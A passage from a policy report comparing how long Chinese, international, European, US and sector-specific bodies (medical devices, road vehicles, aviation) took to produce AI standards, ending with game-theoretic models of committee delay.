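Foreign companies have since gained a more regular place in TC260. In spring 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the group has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. Membership gives them access to meetings and drafts, but it is too early to tell whether they will help write the texts.

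### How a "recommended" standard becomes a condition of approval

GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but providers of many public AI services have little choice but to use it, because the authorities use it when they process filings.

Under the technical document, a provider already marked every requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attached evidence. Its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal matters signed the report, which the provider submitted to the authorities with its filing. Pinsent Masons' *China issues guidance for generative AI service providers* adds that the authorities could use the technical document to judge a service's security.

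The document still allowed a provider to use a different safety measure if it explained the measure in detail and proved that it worked equally well. A provider that failed a requirement therefore had to give an explanation in the report, but was not automatically refused.

The introduction to the final standard links it to filing, registration and testing, mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of AI agents, goes further and states that providers "must satisfy" the standard. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly. There is good evidence that providers have to report against the standard, but much less on how often a poor report stops a service.

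### Training data and labelling

TC260 worked in parallel on a standard for the data used in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns general knowledge from very large amounts of data. The consultation opened on 3 April 2024, and the authorities issued the final text, GB/T 45652-2025, on 25 April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standard*. The standard took 12½ months from draft to issue and 19 months from draft to its date of effect, 1 November 2025. The service standard went out for comment seven weeks after this one but has the same issue and effect dates. A third standard, on data annotation, also came out in April 2025. TC260 seems to have finished the three as a package, so the issue dates are a poor guide to how long each one needed.

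The final version sets more numerical requirements than the draft. The draft, SAMR and SAC's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), required providers to identify risky content and record the result. The final version, SAMR and SAC's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), sets a 5% ceiling on illegal and unhealthy content, in line with the service standard. The draft also required several sources for each type of data, and the final version adds that each source must supply at least 1%. Read literally, that allows at most 100 sources for Chinese text, for example, although developers commonly collect text from far more websites. A provider would have to count a whole web crawl as one source or ignore the rule.

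On 19 December 2025, seven weeks after the standard took effect, CSET had still not found a public copy of the full text. The copy that MLex hosts has a digital timestamp of 21 May 2025, so the text existed by then. CSET calls the practice of withholding new standards for months a step backward in transparency.

The mandatory labelling standard, GB 45438-2025 (*Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence*), covers visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones, such as information stored in the file. SAMR and SAC issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect six months later, on 1 September.

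Here too, TC260 had a quicker document before the mandatory standard. Its practice guide on labelling was already available in 2023, and the October 2023 draft on generative AI services directed providers to follow it. The mandatory standard came at least 16½ months after the guide. TC260 has therefore used both of its quicker kinds of document to prepare for a national standard.

### The newest texts

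In 2026 most of the new work concerns AI agents and chatbots that imitate people. TC260 is writing mandatory standards on both.

**Human-like AI.** The CAC published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025 and final rules in April 2026. TC260 began its standard alongside the rules so that the two would match. The draft standard now needs major revisions because of the final rules, and the working group's leaders expect approval for publication in April 2027, a year after the rules. Members have argued about how to prevent users from relying too heavily on a chatbot, how to protect children, and how much control users should have over a chatbot's memory of them.

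**Agents.** The CAC proposed this standard, and China Mobile, the state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting. It would cover identity checks, the permissions an agent has on a device, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent is still unclear, that the technology is immature, and that binding rules could hold back innovation. These concerns are reasonable because the standard would be mandatory, so companies couldn't choose another way to comply, as they could with a recommended standard.

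TC260 is publishing practice guides in the meantime. One draft covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent*. TC260 released two more on 29 July 2026, one on AI browsers and one on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools (USITO, *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines*, 2026). Guides can also take months. TC260 released a draft guide on responding to generative AI incidents in December 2024 and updated it in September 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

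### For and against the two-step model

The main argument for TC260's approach is that companies did not have to wait. Without the technical document, a provider filing a service in 2024 would have had legal duties but no common test until at least April 2025. People could also try out the early text, and TC260 could drop requirements that had worked badly before they entered a national standard. The final standard's detailed assessment methods and rules for on-device models are the sort of thing drafters learn from use.

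The main argument against it is that the first version largely determined the second. All the main pass marks stayed the same, and the only public consultation before they came into use lasted two weeks. By the time outsiders had 60 days to comment, companies had already built their question banks and procedures around those marks. Many of the same organisations also wrote both versions, so a fresh review was unlikely.

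TC260 also moved quickly for reasons that other bodies can't easily copy. The CAC had already decided the policy, and the drafters came from one country and worked under one regulator. A committee that first has to agree on what counts as a risk would save less time by publishing a technical document.

But TC260 could have heard from more people by running its 2023 consultation for 60 days instead of 14. That would have delayed the technical document by only about six weeks, and companies would still have had it more than a year before the national standard.

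## Project records: medical devices, road vehicles and aviation

Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft can approve a product before an AI standard for it is finished, because they can examine the evidence for that product alone. Companies in these sectors could therefore sell products without a document like the one TC260 rushed out for generative AI. Writing the documents for these sectors has taken from one year, for a United Nations rule on lane keeping, to more than seven so far, for an aviation standard that is still a draft.

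### Medical devices: pre-approved changes

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device generally has to apply to the FDA again. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, this applies to all three main routes to market: clearance for devices similar to an existing one, authorisation for new types of device, and full approval for the riskiest devices. The rule is less suited to software that its maker could retrain every few months than to a device such as a hip implant.

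The FDA can authorise planned changes along with the device itself if the company includes a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in its original application. The plan lists the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and release the update only if it does at least as well as the old version on a fixed set of test scans. Using the software on a new group of patients, such as children, would normally need another application.

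| Event | Date | Months since discussion paper |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | April 2019 | 0 |
| Action plan promises draft guidance | January 2021 | 21 |
| Congress writes change plans into law | 29 December 2022 | 45 |
| Draft guidance | April 2023 | 48 |
| Final guidance | 4 December 2024 | 68 |

About 70% of the time passed before the FDA published a full draft for comment. The agency may have wanted clear legal authority first, since the draft came out about three months after Congress provided it. It was probably already preparing the draft when the law passed, because the docket number in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) dates from 2022.

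The guidance changed little in the remaining 20 months. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) describes the final text as largely consistent with the draft, with some notable changes, and Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) reaches a similar view. One change widened the scope from machine learning to AI-enabled software in general.

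In February 2020, ten months after the discussion paper and more than three years before the draft guidance, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance together with a plan for future changes to it. The software helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. In 2018, the FDA had also authorised an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease as a new type of device. This kind of authorisation comes with "special controls", requirements that later devices of the same type must also meet, so one decision can work a little like a standard. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices.

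In 2022 AAMI, the American association for medical device standards, published a report on how to apply ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks, to machine learning. AAMI and BSI published a fuller guide, numbered 34971, the following year. It covers risks that ordinary devices don't have, such as training data that includes too few patients of a certain kind. A company can use the same analysis to assess the changes in its PCCP. The guide came out more than a year before the FDA's final guidance, and it was easier to write because ISO 14971 already set out the process.

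### Road vehicles: one rule for behaviour, another document for method

The United Nations forum on vehicle rules made automated driving one of its priorities in June 2019 and adopted its first regulation on the subject, UN Regulation No. 157, in June 2020. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, 19 months after the forum set its priorities. On roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, it allows a car to keep its lane, speed and distance without the driver's constant attention. An amendment in June 2022 raised the maximum speed for this from 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

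The one-year figure leaves out the work a group under the forum had done on automated steering since 2015, which brings the total to more than five years. The forum also avoided the hardest question, which is how a company should build or check a machine learning system. The regulation specifies what the car must do, such as when it must brake, how far it must stay behind the vehicle ahead and how it must hand control back to the driver, so governments did not have to agree on what counts as good training data.

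The forum adopted a second regulation in March 2024, on systems that assist a driver who stays responsible. It planned to vote in June 2026 on a much broader one, for automated driving in general.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification written by ISO's committee for vehicle electronics, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, which the first UN regulation left out. It addresses requirements, data, testing and the evidence a carmaker needs to argue that its system is safe enough.

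| Event | Date | Months since registration |
|---|---|---|
| Project registered | 10 September 2021 | 0 |
| Draft specification | 6 August 2024 | 35 |
| Published | 13 December 2024 | 39 |
| Marked for revision | 10 February 2026 | 53 |
| Part 1 of a full standard registered | 7 October 2026 | 61 |

ISO's *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* and DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German page for the project, both give the starting date. The specification took 39 months, about the same as SC 42's median, even though this type needs only a committee vote and the median comes mostly from full standards. The draft reached its final form within about four months. As with SC 42's logging standard, the experts spent most of the time producing the text, so a lighter vote could save only a little.

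According to ISO's catalogue page, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is 172 pages long and covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning. It does not go into detail on specific methods such as deep neural networks, which most carmakers use to recognise pedestrians and traffic signs from camera images.

ISO marked the specification for revision fourteen months after publishing it. ISO's record of the published edition (2024) shows two abandoned preliminary projects for successor documents. ISO then switched to a full International Standard in several parts. Part 1, listed as *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, contains only definitions and concepts, so the requirements will have to come in later parts. ISO registered Part 1 two days after its new 36-month limit took effect, so the committee has until October 2029 to reach the approval stage, or a year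 longer with an extension. The existing specification reaches its six-year limit in December 2030. If the later parts start much after Part 1, carmakers could face a gap between the specification's expiry and the new requirements.

ISO (2021) presented the project to the UN's working party on automated vehicles in the month the project began, and the working party agreed to hear updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules, the papers for that session also included a draft ISO standard on hazards that arise when a car's sensors or software perform poorly without breaking down.

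National authorities approved cars in the meantime. Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under UN Regulation No. 157 in December 2021, three years before ISO published its specification. EU law lets a national authority provisionally approve technology that no existing rule covers. The approval is valid only in that authority's country while the European Commission decides whether to extend it to other countries.

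In the United States, by contrast, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the federal regulator steps in afterwards with investigations and recalls. Since June 2021 it has also required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. States can also require permits, as California does for driverless cars.

### Aviation: the joint standard

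EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based engineering association, began joint work on machine learning in 2019 through EUROCAE's WG-114 and SAE's G-34. Their main project is a single standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE.

Existing aviation standards assume that people design the software. An engineer can take a requirement, such as "warn the crew below 500 feet", and point to the lines of code that meet it. In a neural network that recognises runways, the behaviour comes from millions of numbers set during training, and nobody can match each number to a requirement. The new standard therefore adds checks on the training data and the learning process.

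| Event | Date | Months since June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| EUROCAE group set up | June 2019 | 0 |
| First report, on gaps in existing standards | 30 April 2021 | 22 |
| Committee reviews draft 5B of the standard | December 2023 | 54 |
| Report on terms | 12 December 2024 | 66 |
| First SAE ballot ends | 7 April 2025 | 70 |
| EUROCAE consultation opens | 1 August 2025 | 74 |
| EUROCAE's current target | 31 December 2026 | 90 |

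Most of the dates come from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the group's presentation to the US aviation regulator, the FAA. The group was already late with its first report, which it had planned to release within six months. The group's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, dates that report to 31 December 2020, four months before the SAE edition, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The page also gives 31 December for the report on terms, so these dates are probably placeholders for the year. The current target date may be a placeholder too.

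That target has moved at least three times. A copy of the EUROCAE page from around mid-2025 gives 31 December 2025. The target then became June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) later put it in the third quarter of 2026. By late October 2026 the target was the end of the year, and the standard was still a draft. The planned accompanying reports have also been delayed. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish its worked examples by mid-2026, but EUROCAE now expects them in June 2027.

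The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the EUROCAE consultation then added more. A second ballot was planned for March 2026. Both organisations have to approve the same text, so any change one needs must also be acceptable to the other.

The committee has already cut the scope to finish a first edition, which SAE Update (2024), SAE's magazine, called a "minimum viable product". The draft covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes aviation's two highest safety levels, which apply to functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Human factors and information security will have separate reports, and a second edition should add reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The title has also narrowed, from products "implementing AI" on the mid-2025 page to systems "implemented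 with Machine Learning" now.

A narrow first edition could still help companies by giving them an agreed method for lower-risk functions, and experience with those functions could support the second edition. But the functions where a wrong answer would do the most harm would go longest without an agreed method.

### Aviation: the European regulator's rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took an approach closer to TC260's. It published interim guidance first and is now turning it into rules.

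In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss developer of machine learning for aircraft, studied whether existing guidance could work for neural networks. EASA says a second project with the company lasted ten months and led to a 136-page report. According to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the agency used some of the findings in its first guidance on machine learning, which it released for consultation in April 2021.

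The guidance, which EASA calls a concept paper, has since grown in steps. EASA (2026) sorts AI systems by how much they do without people:

- **Level 1** systems assist a person, for example by pointing out a possible hazard.
- **Level 2** systems make some decisions or take some actions automatically, under human oversight.
- **Level 3** systems work with little or no human involvement at the time.

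The 2021 guidance covered Level 1. The March 2024 edition added Level 2, and a proposed third edition, published on 3 June 2026, added Level 3. EASA (2026) gave the industry ten weeks to comment, until 12 August.

EASA published its first proposed rules on 10 November 2025, 55 months after the first draft guidance. They apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation and cover systems that assist people or work with them. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which defines the rulemaking task, names the 2024 guidance as the basis, so the rules start one level behind the newest guidance.

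The proposal also refers to the joint standard, which was still a draft and might change. EASA had followed that work closely, and by December 2023 the committee was matching EASA's objectives with those in its own text. The FAA and the Brazilian regulator also took part. If EASA accepts the finished standard as a way to comply, companies will know what evidence to provide.

EASA's rules are also behind schedule. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) scheduled a second proposal, adapting the general rules to particular areas of aviation, for the first quarter of 2026, and another for the fourth quarter. EASA also planned to send the European Commission a formal opinion on the second proposal by the end of the year. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its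 responses or the second proposal. An opinion before the end of 2026 therefore looks unlikely.

Until the rules are final, EASA can use its guidance, which shows applicants what evidence it will probably want. It can also set special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design with a feature that the published rules don't cover. It did this in July 2019 for small aircraft that take off vertically, so that companies developing air taxis could start certification before the full rules were ready. The FAA can also set special conditions.

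Case-by-case approval works less well when the regulator doesn't know what evidence would be enough. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) finds great potential in uses such as collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. It was published 21 months after the underlying research ended in September 2024. EASA also suggests that a ground-based software tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces.

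### Strong regulators, accidents and liability

A strong regulator did not make the documents quick. The FDA, a single agency that holds no vote, still needed 68 months. It had little reason to rush because it could authorise devices one at a time and even try out change plans on real applications. TC260 and NIST were much faster on generative AI, but Chinese companies were waiting for a way to comply and NIST had a presidential deadline. A regulator's power seems to speed up a document mainly when the regulator or the companies cannot do without that document.

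Regulators do speed up access to the market. Caption Guidance and the Mercedes system both reached customers years before the matching guidance or standard was final. But companies learn what the regulator expects through their own applications, which favours those that have been through the process before. A small company without that experience would gain more from a published text.

Regulators can also make a committee more careful. EUROCAE's group wants authorities to accept its standard as a means of compliance, so the text has to satisfy the people who would be responsible if they approved an unsafe aircraft. This is a good reason to leave out the highest-risk functions, and it may explain some of the time the standard has taken. But the subject is also difficult, and the dates don't show how much of the time is due to each cause.

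Accidents tend to bring quick action against the company involved, but they don't tend to speed up standards. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. ISO had started its specification two years before that crash and published it 14 months afterwards, and those dates don't suggest that the crash changed the pace. The UN regulation came two years after a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. That crash may have added urgency, but the steering group had already been working for three years when it happened.

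Aviation has a long tradition of learning from accidents but very little experience of machine learning in critical functions, because regulators don't yet know how to approve it there. A committee that sets requirements for such functions therefore has to rely on tests and argument. Lower-risk uses could supply some of this experience, which is another reason to start with them.

Liability could lead companies to support a standard or to resist it. A carmaker that might have to defend its design in court benefits if it can show that it followed a published method. But a company may resist a strict requirement, because a court could treat failure to meet it as evidence of negligence. The dates don't show which effect was stronger. The clearest sign of liability's influence is in the content of UN Regulation No. 157, which requires the car to record when the system was active and when it asked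 the driver to take over. After a crash, investigators can use that record to work out whether the person or the car was driving.

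## The bodies compared on the same clock

The records of SC 42, JTC 21, NIST, TC260 and the sector regulators start from different events, so their headline times can't be ranked directly. The table below gives two times to publication, in months, for each finished document. The first runs from project approval, or from a public authority's order if there was no project vote. The second runs from the first full draft that outsiders could read.

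Some of SC 42's starting dates are more certain than its committee papers alone suggest. The AI Standards Hub dates the start of ISO/IEC 42001 to 26 August 2020, and iTeh Standards gives a due date exactly three years later, which fits a 36-month project. DIN dates the start of the impact assessment standard, 42005, to 9 August 2022. For 42006, on bodies that audit AI management systems, ISO/IEC (2025) gives a due date of 28 February 2025, which suggests approval on 28 February 2023.

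| Document | Agreement needed | Project or order to publication (months) | First full public draft to publication (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | Vote of national bodies | 40 | 13 |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Vote of national bodies | 34 | 15 to 16 |
| ISO/IEC 42006, audit bodies | Vote of national bodies | 28 | Missing |
| ISO/IEC 22989, terminology | Vote of national bodies | 40 to 52 | 13 |
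| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Vote of national bodies | At least 39 | 12½ |
| ISO/IEC 23053, machine-learning framework | Vote of national bodies | At least 32 | Missing |
| ISO/IEC 5338, 5259-1 and 12792 | Vote of national bodies | 38 to 50 | Missing |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 and TS 12791 | Two-thirds vote in the committee | 32 to 55 | Missing |
| EN 18286, quality management | Weighted vote, 34 countries | 21 | 9 |
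| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Agency alone | 25 | 10 |
| NIST AI 600-1, SP 800-218A and AI 100-5 | Agency alone | 9 | 3 |
| TC260-003, generative AI services | TC260 alone | Missing | 4½ |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI services | TC260 vote, then state approval | 16 | 13 |
| GB/T 45652, pre-training data | TC260 vote, then state approval | Missing | 12½, to issue |
| GB 45438, labelling | TC260 vote, then state approval | Missing | Missing |
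| FDA guidance on change plans | Agency alone | Missing | 20 |
| UN Regulation No. 157, lane keeping | Vote of governments | 12 | Missing |
| ISO/PAS 8800, AI in road vehicles | Simple majority in the committee | 39 | 4 |

In the table, the clock for EN 18286 stops at 23 July 2026, the date that BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) gives for the British edition. The clock for GB/T 45654 starts at the call for drafters and stops when the text went online. The public draft of ISO/PAS 8800 was the draft for the committee's own vote. The table leaves out technical reports and national copies of finished standards.

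The draft dates for SC 42 come from national sources and may be a few weeks late. The AI Standards Hub dates the 42001 draft to 9 November 2022, a month later than the British comment deadline implies. DIN gives only the month, June 2021, for the terminology draft.

SC 42 is the only body with enough cases for a median. Adding ISO/IEC 42001 to the seven well-dated documents in the earlier sample leaves the median at about 40 months. NIST has finished four documents, but three came from the same executive order and appeared on the same day, so those three count as little more than one case.

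### Unfinished projects

| Project | Last known to be unfinished | Months since project or order | Months since first full public draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983 | October 2026 | 88 | 15 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, verification and validation | June 2026 | 46 | No public draft |
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse risk | December 2026 | 37 | 28 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22443, societal concerns | June 2026 | 33 | No public draft |
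| Generative AI amendments to 22989 and 23053 | June 2026 | 32 | Missing |
| prEN 18228, risk management | November 2026 | 31 | 6 |
| ISO/IEC 24970, logging | June 2026 | 26 | 6½ |
| NIST AI 800-2, benchmark evaluations | December 2026 | Missing | 10 |

TC260's mandatory standards on AI agents and human-like chatbots are also unfinished, and their starting dates are missing.

NIST's record looks the most different in this table. The October 2023 order led to four drafts in April 2024, according to Orrick's *Department of Commerce announces new actions related to Executive Order on AI* (2024), and a fifth, AI 800-1, in July. NIST finished three of the April drafts on the 270th day after the order, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, so the nine months in the first table apply to only three of the five documents. AI 800-1 has already taken longer than ISO/IEC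 42005 and 42006 took from approval to publication.

### Management systems: ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286

These two standards do similar jobs, and an auditor can check a company against either.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Project approved | 26 August 2020 | 16 October 2024 |
| First full public draft | 9 November 2022 | 30 October 2025 |
| Published | 18 December 2023 | 23 July 2026 |
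| Project to draft | 26½ months | 12½ months |
| Draft to publication | 13 months | 9 months |
| Whole project | 40 months | 21 months |

EN 18286 took about half as long as the ISO/IEC standard, although both bodies decide by a vote of countries. SC 42 has more participating countries (49 in 2025) than CEN-CENELEC has member countries (34), but this explains little of the gap, because 14 of the 18½ months' difference built up before either draft went out for its main vote. Length doesn't explain it either, since the published ISO/IEC text has 51 pages, according to ISO, and the draft European one has about 55.

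JTC 21 had a narrower task than SC 42. EN 18286 covers organisations that provide AI systems, while ISO/IEC 42001 also covers those that only use them. SC 42 also had to agree on the contents of its standard, whereas Article 17 of the AI Act had already listed what EN 18286 must include. adamleonsmith goes through that list, which includes design controls, testing, data management and incident reporting.

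Both committees also started with existing text. SC 42 used the structure shared by ISO's management system standards, which has fixed clause titles and core definitions but no text specific to AI. JTC 21 took many of its definitions from the same material and could also consult ISO/IEC 42001, the first management system standard for AI.

The gap also depends on the starting event. EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request, and ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months from SC 42's first preliminary work. Measured this way, the European standard took about a quarter less time, not half the time.

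### Generative AI: NIST AI 600-1 and TC260's technical document

| | NIST AI 600-1 | TC260-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Order or rule behind it | Executive order, 30 October 2023 | Interim Measures, in effect August 2023 |
| First public draft | 29 April 2024 | 11 October 2023 |
| Final text | 26 July 2024 | 29 February 2024 |
| Order or rule to final text | 9 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Draft to final text | 3 months | 4½ months |
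| Time for written comments | 34 days | 14 days |
| Content | 12 risks, just over 200 suggested actions | 31 risks, tests with pass marks |

TC260 took less time than NIST counting from the rule, but more time counting from the draft. The first comparison is weaker because the Interim Measures did not order TC260 to write the document and nobody has published the date TC260 started. Allowing for that, the two took about the same time.

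That is surprising, because Chinese providers had to report on their compliance with TC260-003, while American companies could ignore AI 600-1. A document with pass marks might have taken longer in the United States, where companies could have publicly opposed the marks. In China, the regulator had already settled the policy.

This pair gives a rough idea of how fast a national body can work when it has a clear instruction and companies are waiting. It can't show how an agency compares with an international committee, since neither document needed a second country's agreement.

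### Are agencies fast and consensus bodies slow?

At first the table supports this reading. NIST finished four documents in 9 to 25 months, and SC 42's quickest took 28.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 are both broad, voluntary and meant for almost any organisation that works with AI. The framework took 25 months, counted from the order from Congress, and the standard took 40, not counting ten months of preliminary work by SC 42. Getting dozens of countries to agree probably explains part of the gap. The standard was also harder to write because, unlike NIST's framework, it has to be precise enough for an auditor to certify a company against it.

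But the pattern has several exceptions:

- The FDA decides alone and took 20 months from draft to final guidance, longer than any of the four SC 42 standards with a known draft date.
- NIST's framework took 10 months from its first full draft, about the same as EN 18286, which needed a vote of 34 countries.
- Governments voted through UN Regulation No. 157 within a year of making automated driving a priority, not counting earlier preparatory work.

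Building on existing text affects how quickly a document is finished at least as much as the type of body that writes it. AI 600-1 extends NIST's risk framework, and SP 800-218A extends its framework for secure software development. AI 100-5, a plan for American work on standards abroad, draws on an earlier federal plan. Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, called the April drafts "substantial but incremental". NIST named no parent document for AI 800-1, which is still a draft. The revocation of Biden's order may also have delayed it, so this comparison within one agency is only suggestive.

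Europe is a better test, because its national bodies sometimes vote on a text that SC 42 has already finished. DIN began its project on the European edition of the terminology standard on 21 November 2022, and CEN approved it seven months later, on 26 June 2023. DIN began its project on the risk management guidance on 7 July 2023, and BSI (2024) had renumbered its copy as a European standard by 29 February 2024, less than eight months later. The European edition of ISO/IEC 42001 was similarly quick. The German projects may have begun somewhat after CEN's own. The next adoption, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), went out for comment in Lithuania in August 2026.

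Consultation and approval across 34 countries can take under eight months when the text is already written and needs no changes. NIST took nine months for AI 600-1, but that included writing the text. These adoptions suggest that voting is not what makes consensus bodies slow.

Building on an existing standard doesn't guarantee speed. CMS's *Proposed ISO Standard on Risk Management of AI* explains that the risk management guidance builds on ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on the subject. The guidance still took at least 39 months. The standard for audit bodies took 28 months. It only adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, an existing standard for certification bodies, so its experts had less to argue about.

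The number of voters has a weak effect on speed even inside ISO and IEC. The three lighter documents in the table needed only a committee vote, but they took between 32 and 55 months, no faster than full standards. With so few documents, a saving of three or four months could easily go unnoticed.

Legal force doesn't separate the fast documents from the slow ones either. Voluntary texts are among both the fastest (AI 600-1) and the slowest (the explainability specification, TS 6254). EN 18286 has more legal weight than ISO/IEC 42001 and took half the time.

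Scope is harder to measure but probably affects speed a great deal. The UN regulation covered one driving function, and EN 18286 covered one article of one law. The joint aviation standard, the slowest project in either table, covers machine learning across aircraft and ground systems, even after its committee cut the scope.

The type of body still matters, because an agency can publish a text once it decides the text is good enough, while a committee has to persuade people who may want something else. But NIST's own documents took from nine months to more than 37, a wider spread than the gap between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A new document's scope and starting text are better predictors of how long it will take than the kind of body writing it.

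### Stopping the clock at legal effect

Only six of the 23 finished documents in the first table have a date on which they gained legal or official force, so the other 17 can't be compared on time to legal effect. The six are EN 18286, the four Chinese texts and the UN regulation. NIST's guidance, the fastest group to be published, does not gain such force on its own, and neither do SC 42's standards.

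| Document | Project or priority to publication (months) | To legal effect (months) |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | 12 | 19 |
| GB/T 45654 | 16 | 20 |
| EN 18286 | 21 | 24 |

Only these three documents have dates in both columns, and their order is the same in each. The gap between the quickest and the slowest shrinks from nine months to five, because the UN regulation took seven months to enter into force and EN 18286 took only three to be cited. TC260's technical document had no such delay, since the authorities could use it from its release.

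Measuring only to citation makes the European standard, EN 18286, look faster, because most of the duties it helps companies meet start only on 2 December 2027. Measured to that date, it takes 37½ months from project approval, close to the median time SC 42 takes just to publish a standard. The Chinese standard has no such delay, because providers already had to assess and file their services when it took effect.

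Counting from the Commission's request instead of the project's approval adds 17 months to the time for EN 18286. By that count, the standard takes more than twice as long as the UN regulation to gain legal effect.

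## Models and statistics of how long committees take

Economists mostly explain slow standards committees by conflicts of interest. Companies that have invested in rival designs each want the committee to adopt theirs, and a committee that works by consensus cannot easily overrule a determined group. Each side can therefore hold out and hope the other gives in first, which economists call a war of attrition. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner first applied the idea to standards committees in 1988. The AI records suggest that delay depends more on a document's scope and starting text, so it is unclear how much of it conflict can explain.

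### A committee as a war of attrition

Suppose two groups back rival drafts, and each would rather accept the other's draft than have no standard. Each group gains G more from its own draft than from the other's. Each month without agreement costs each group c in lost business and experts' time.

Neither group can stick to a plan that the other can guess. If everyone knew that group A would give up after ten months, group B would wait for eleven, and A might as well give up now. So each group has to be unpredictable, and that only makes sense if it does equally well by conceding today or by holding out a little longer:

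- Holding out for another month costs c.
- It gains G if the other group concedes during that month.
- If the other group concedes with probability p per month, the cost and the expected gain balance when p × G = c, so p = c/G.

Both groups concede at this rate, so the deadlock ends at a rate of 2c/G per month, and the expected delay is G/(2c) months.

For example, if winning is worth as much as 24 months of delay costs, each group has about a 4% chance of conceding in any month, and the expected delay is 12 months. Half of such deadlocks end within about eight months, but one in seven lasts more than two years. Even after a year of deadlock, the expected wait is another 12 months.

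The groups gain nothing overall by waiting. On average, each group's half chance of winning is worth 12 months of delay costs, and it incurs 12 months of delay costs in the process. Tossing a coin on the first day would give each group the same chance of winning without the delay costs.

Halving the cost of waiting, c, doubles the delay, G/(2c). This may matter in medicine and aviation, where companies lose less by waiting for a standard because regulators can approve their products one at a time.

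### Waiting as a filter for better proposals

In this basic model both groups know everything, so holding out reveals nothing. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe 2009, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2012) adds private information. Each group knows how good its own proposal is but not its rival's. Both benefit from a better standard, but the winner gets a larger share of the benefit (W) than the loser (L).

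A group with a good proposal gains more from winning, so it holds out longer. A group with a weak one concedes early, partly because it will also have to use the standard and the rival's proposal is probably better. The better proposal therefore wins, but after some delay. Each group holds out for a time proportional to its "vested interest", (W − L)/L, where W is the value of winning and L the value of losing. If the two are equal, the groups settle at once.

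The table shows when waiting is worthwhile. It uses one of the paper's example distributions, in which a quarter of proposals are at least twice as good as the worst possible one, and assumes that the groups discount future benefits by 10% a year. The last column compares the value of the outcome, discounted for the wait, with the value of an immediate coin toss.

| Winner's share compared with loser's | Vested interest | Average delay | Value compared with a coin toss |
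|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.5 | 15 months | 14% higher |
| 2 times | 1 | 30 months | Same |
| 3 times | 2 | 60 months | 20% lower |

Adding a third rival proposal raises the delay in the top row from 15 months to 25, because two groups now have to concede. The number of committee members does not matter in itself, so SC 42's 49 participating countries would slow it down in this way only if they backed many different texts.

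A committee can also decide quickly, because if everyone expects one group to stand firm, the other concedes immediately. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that IBM in computers and AT&T in American telecoms may once have been expected to stand firm.

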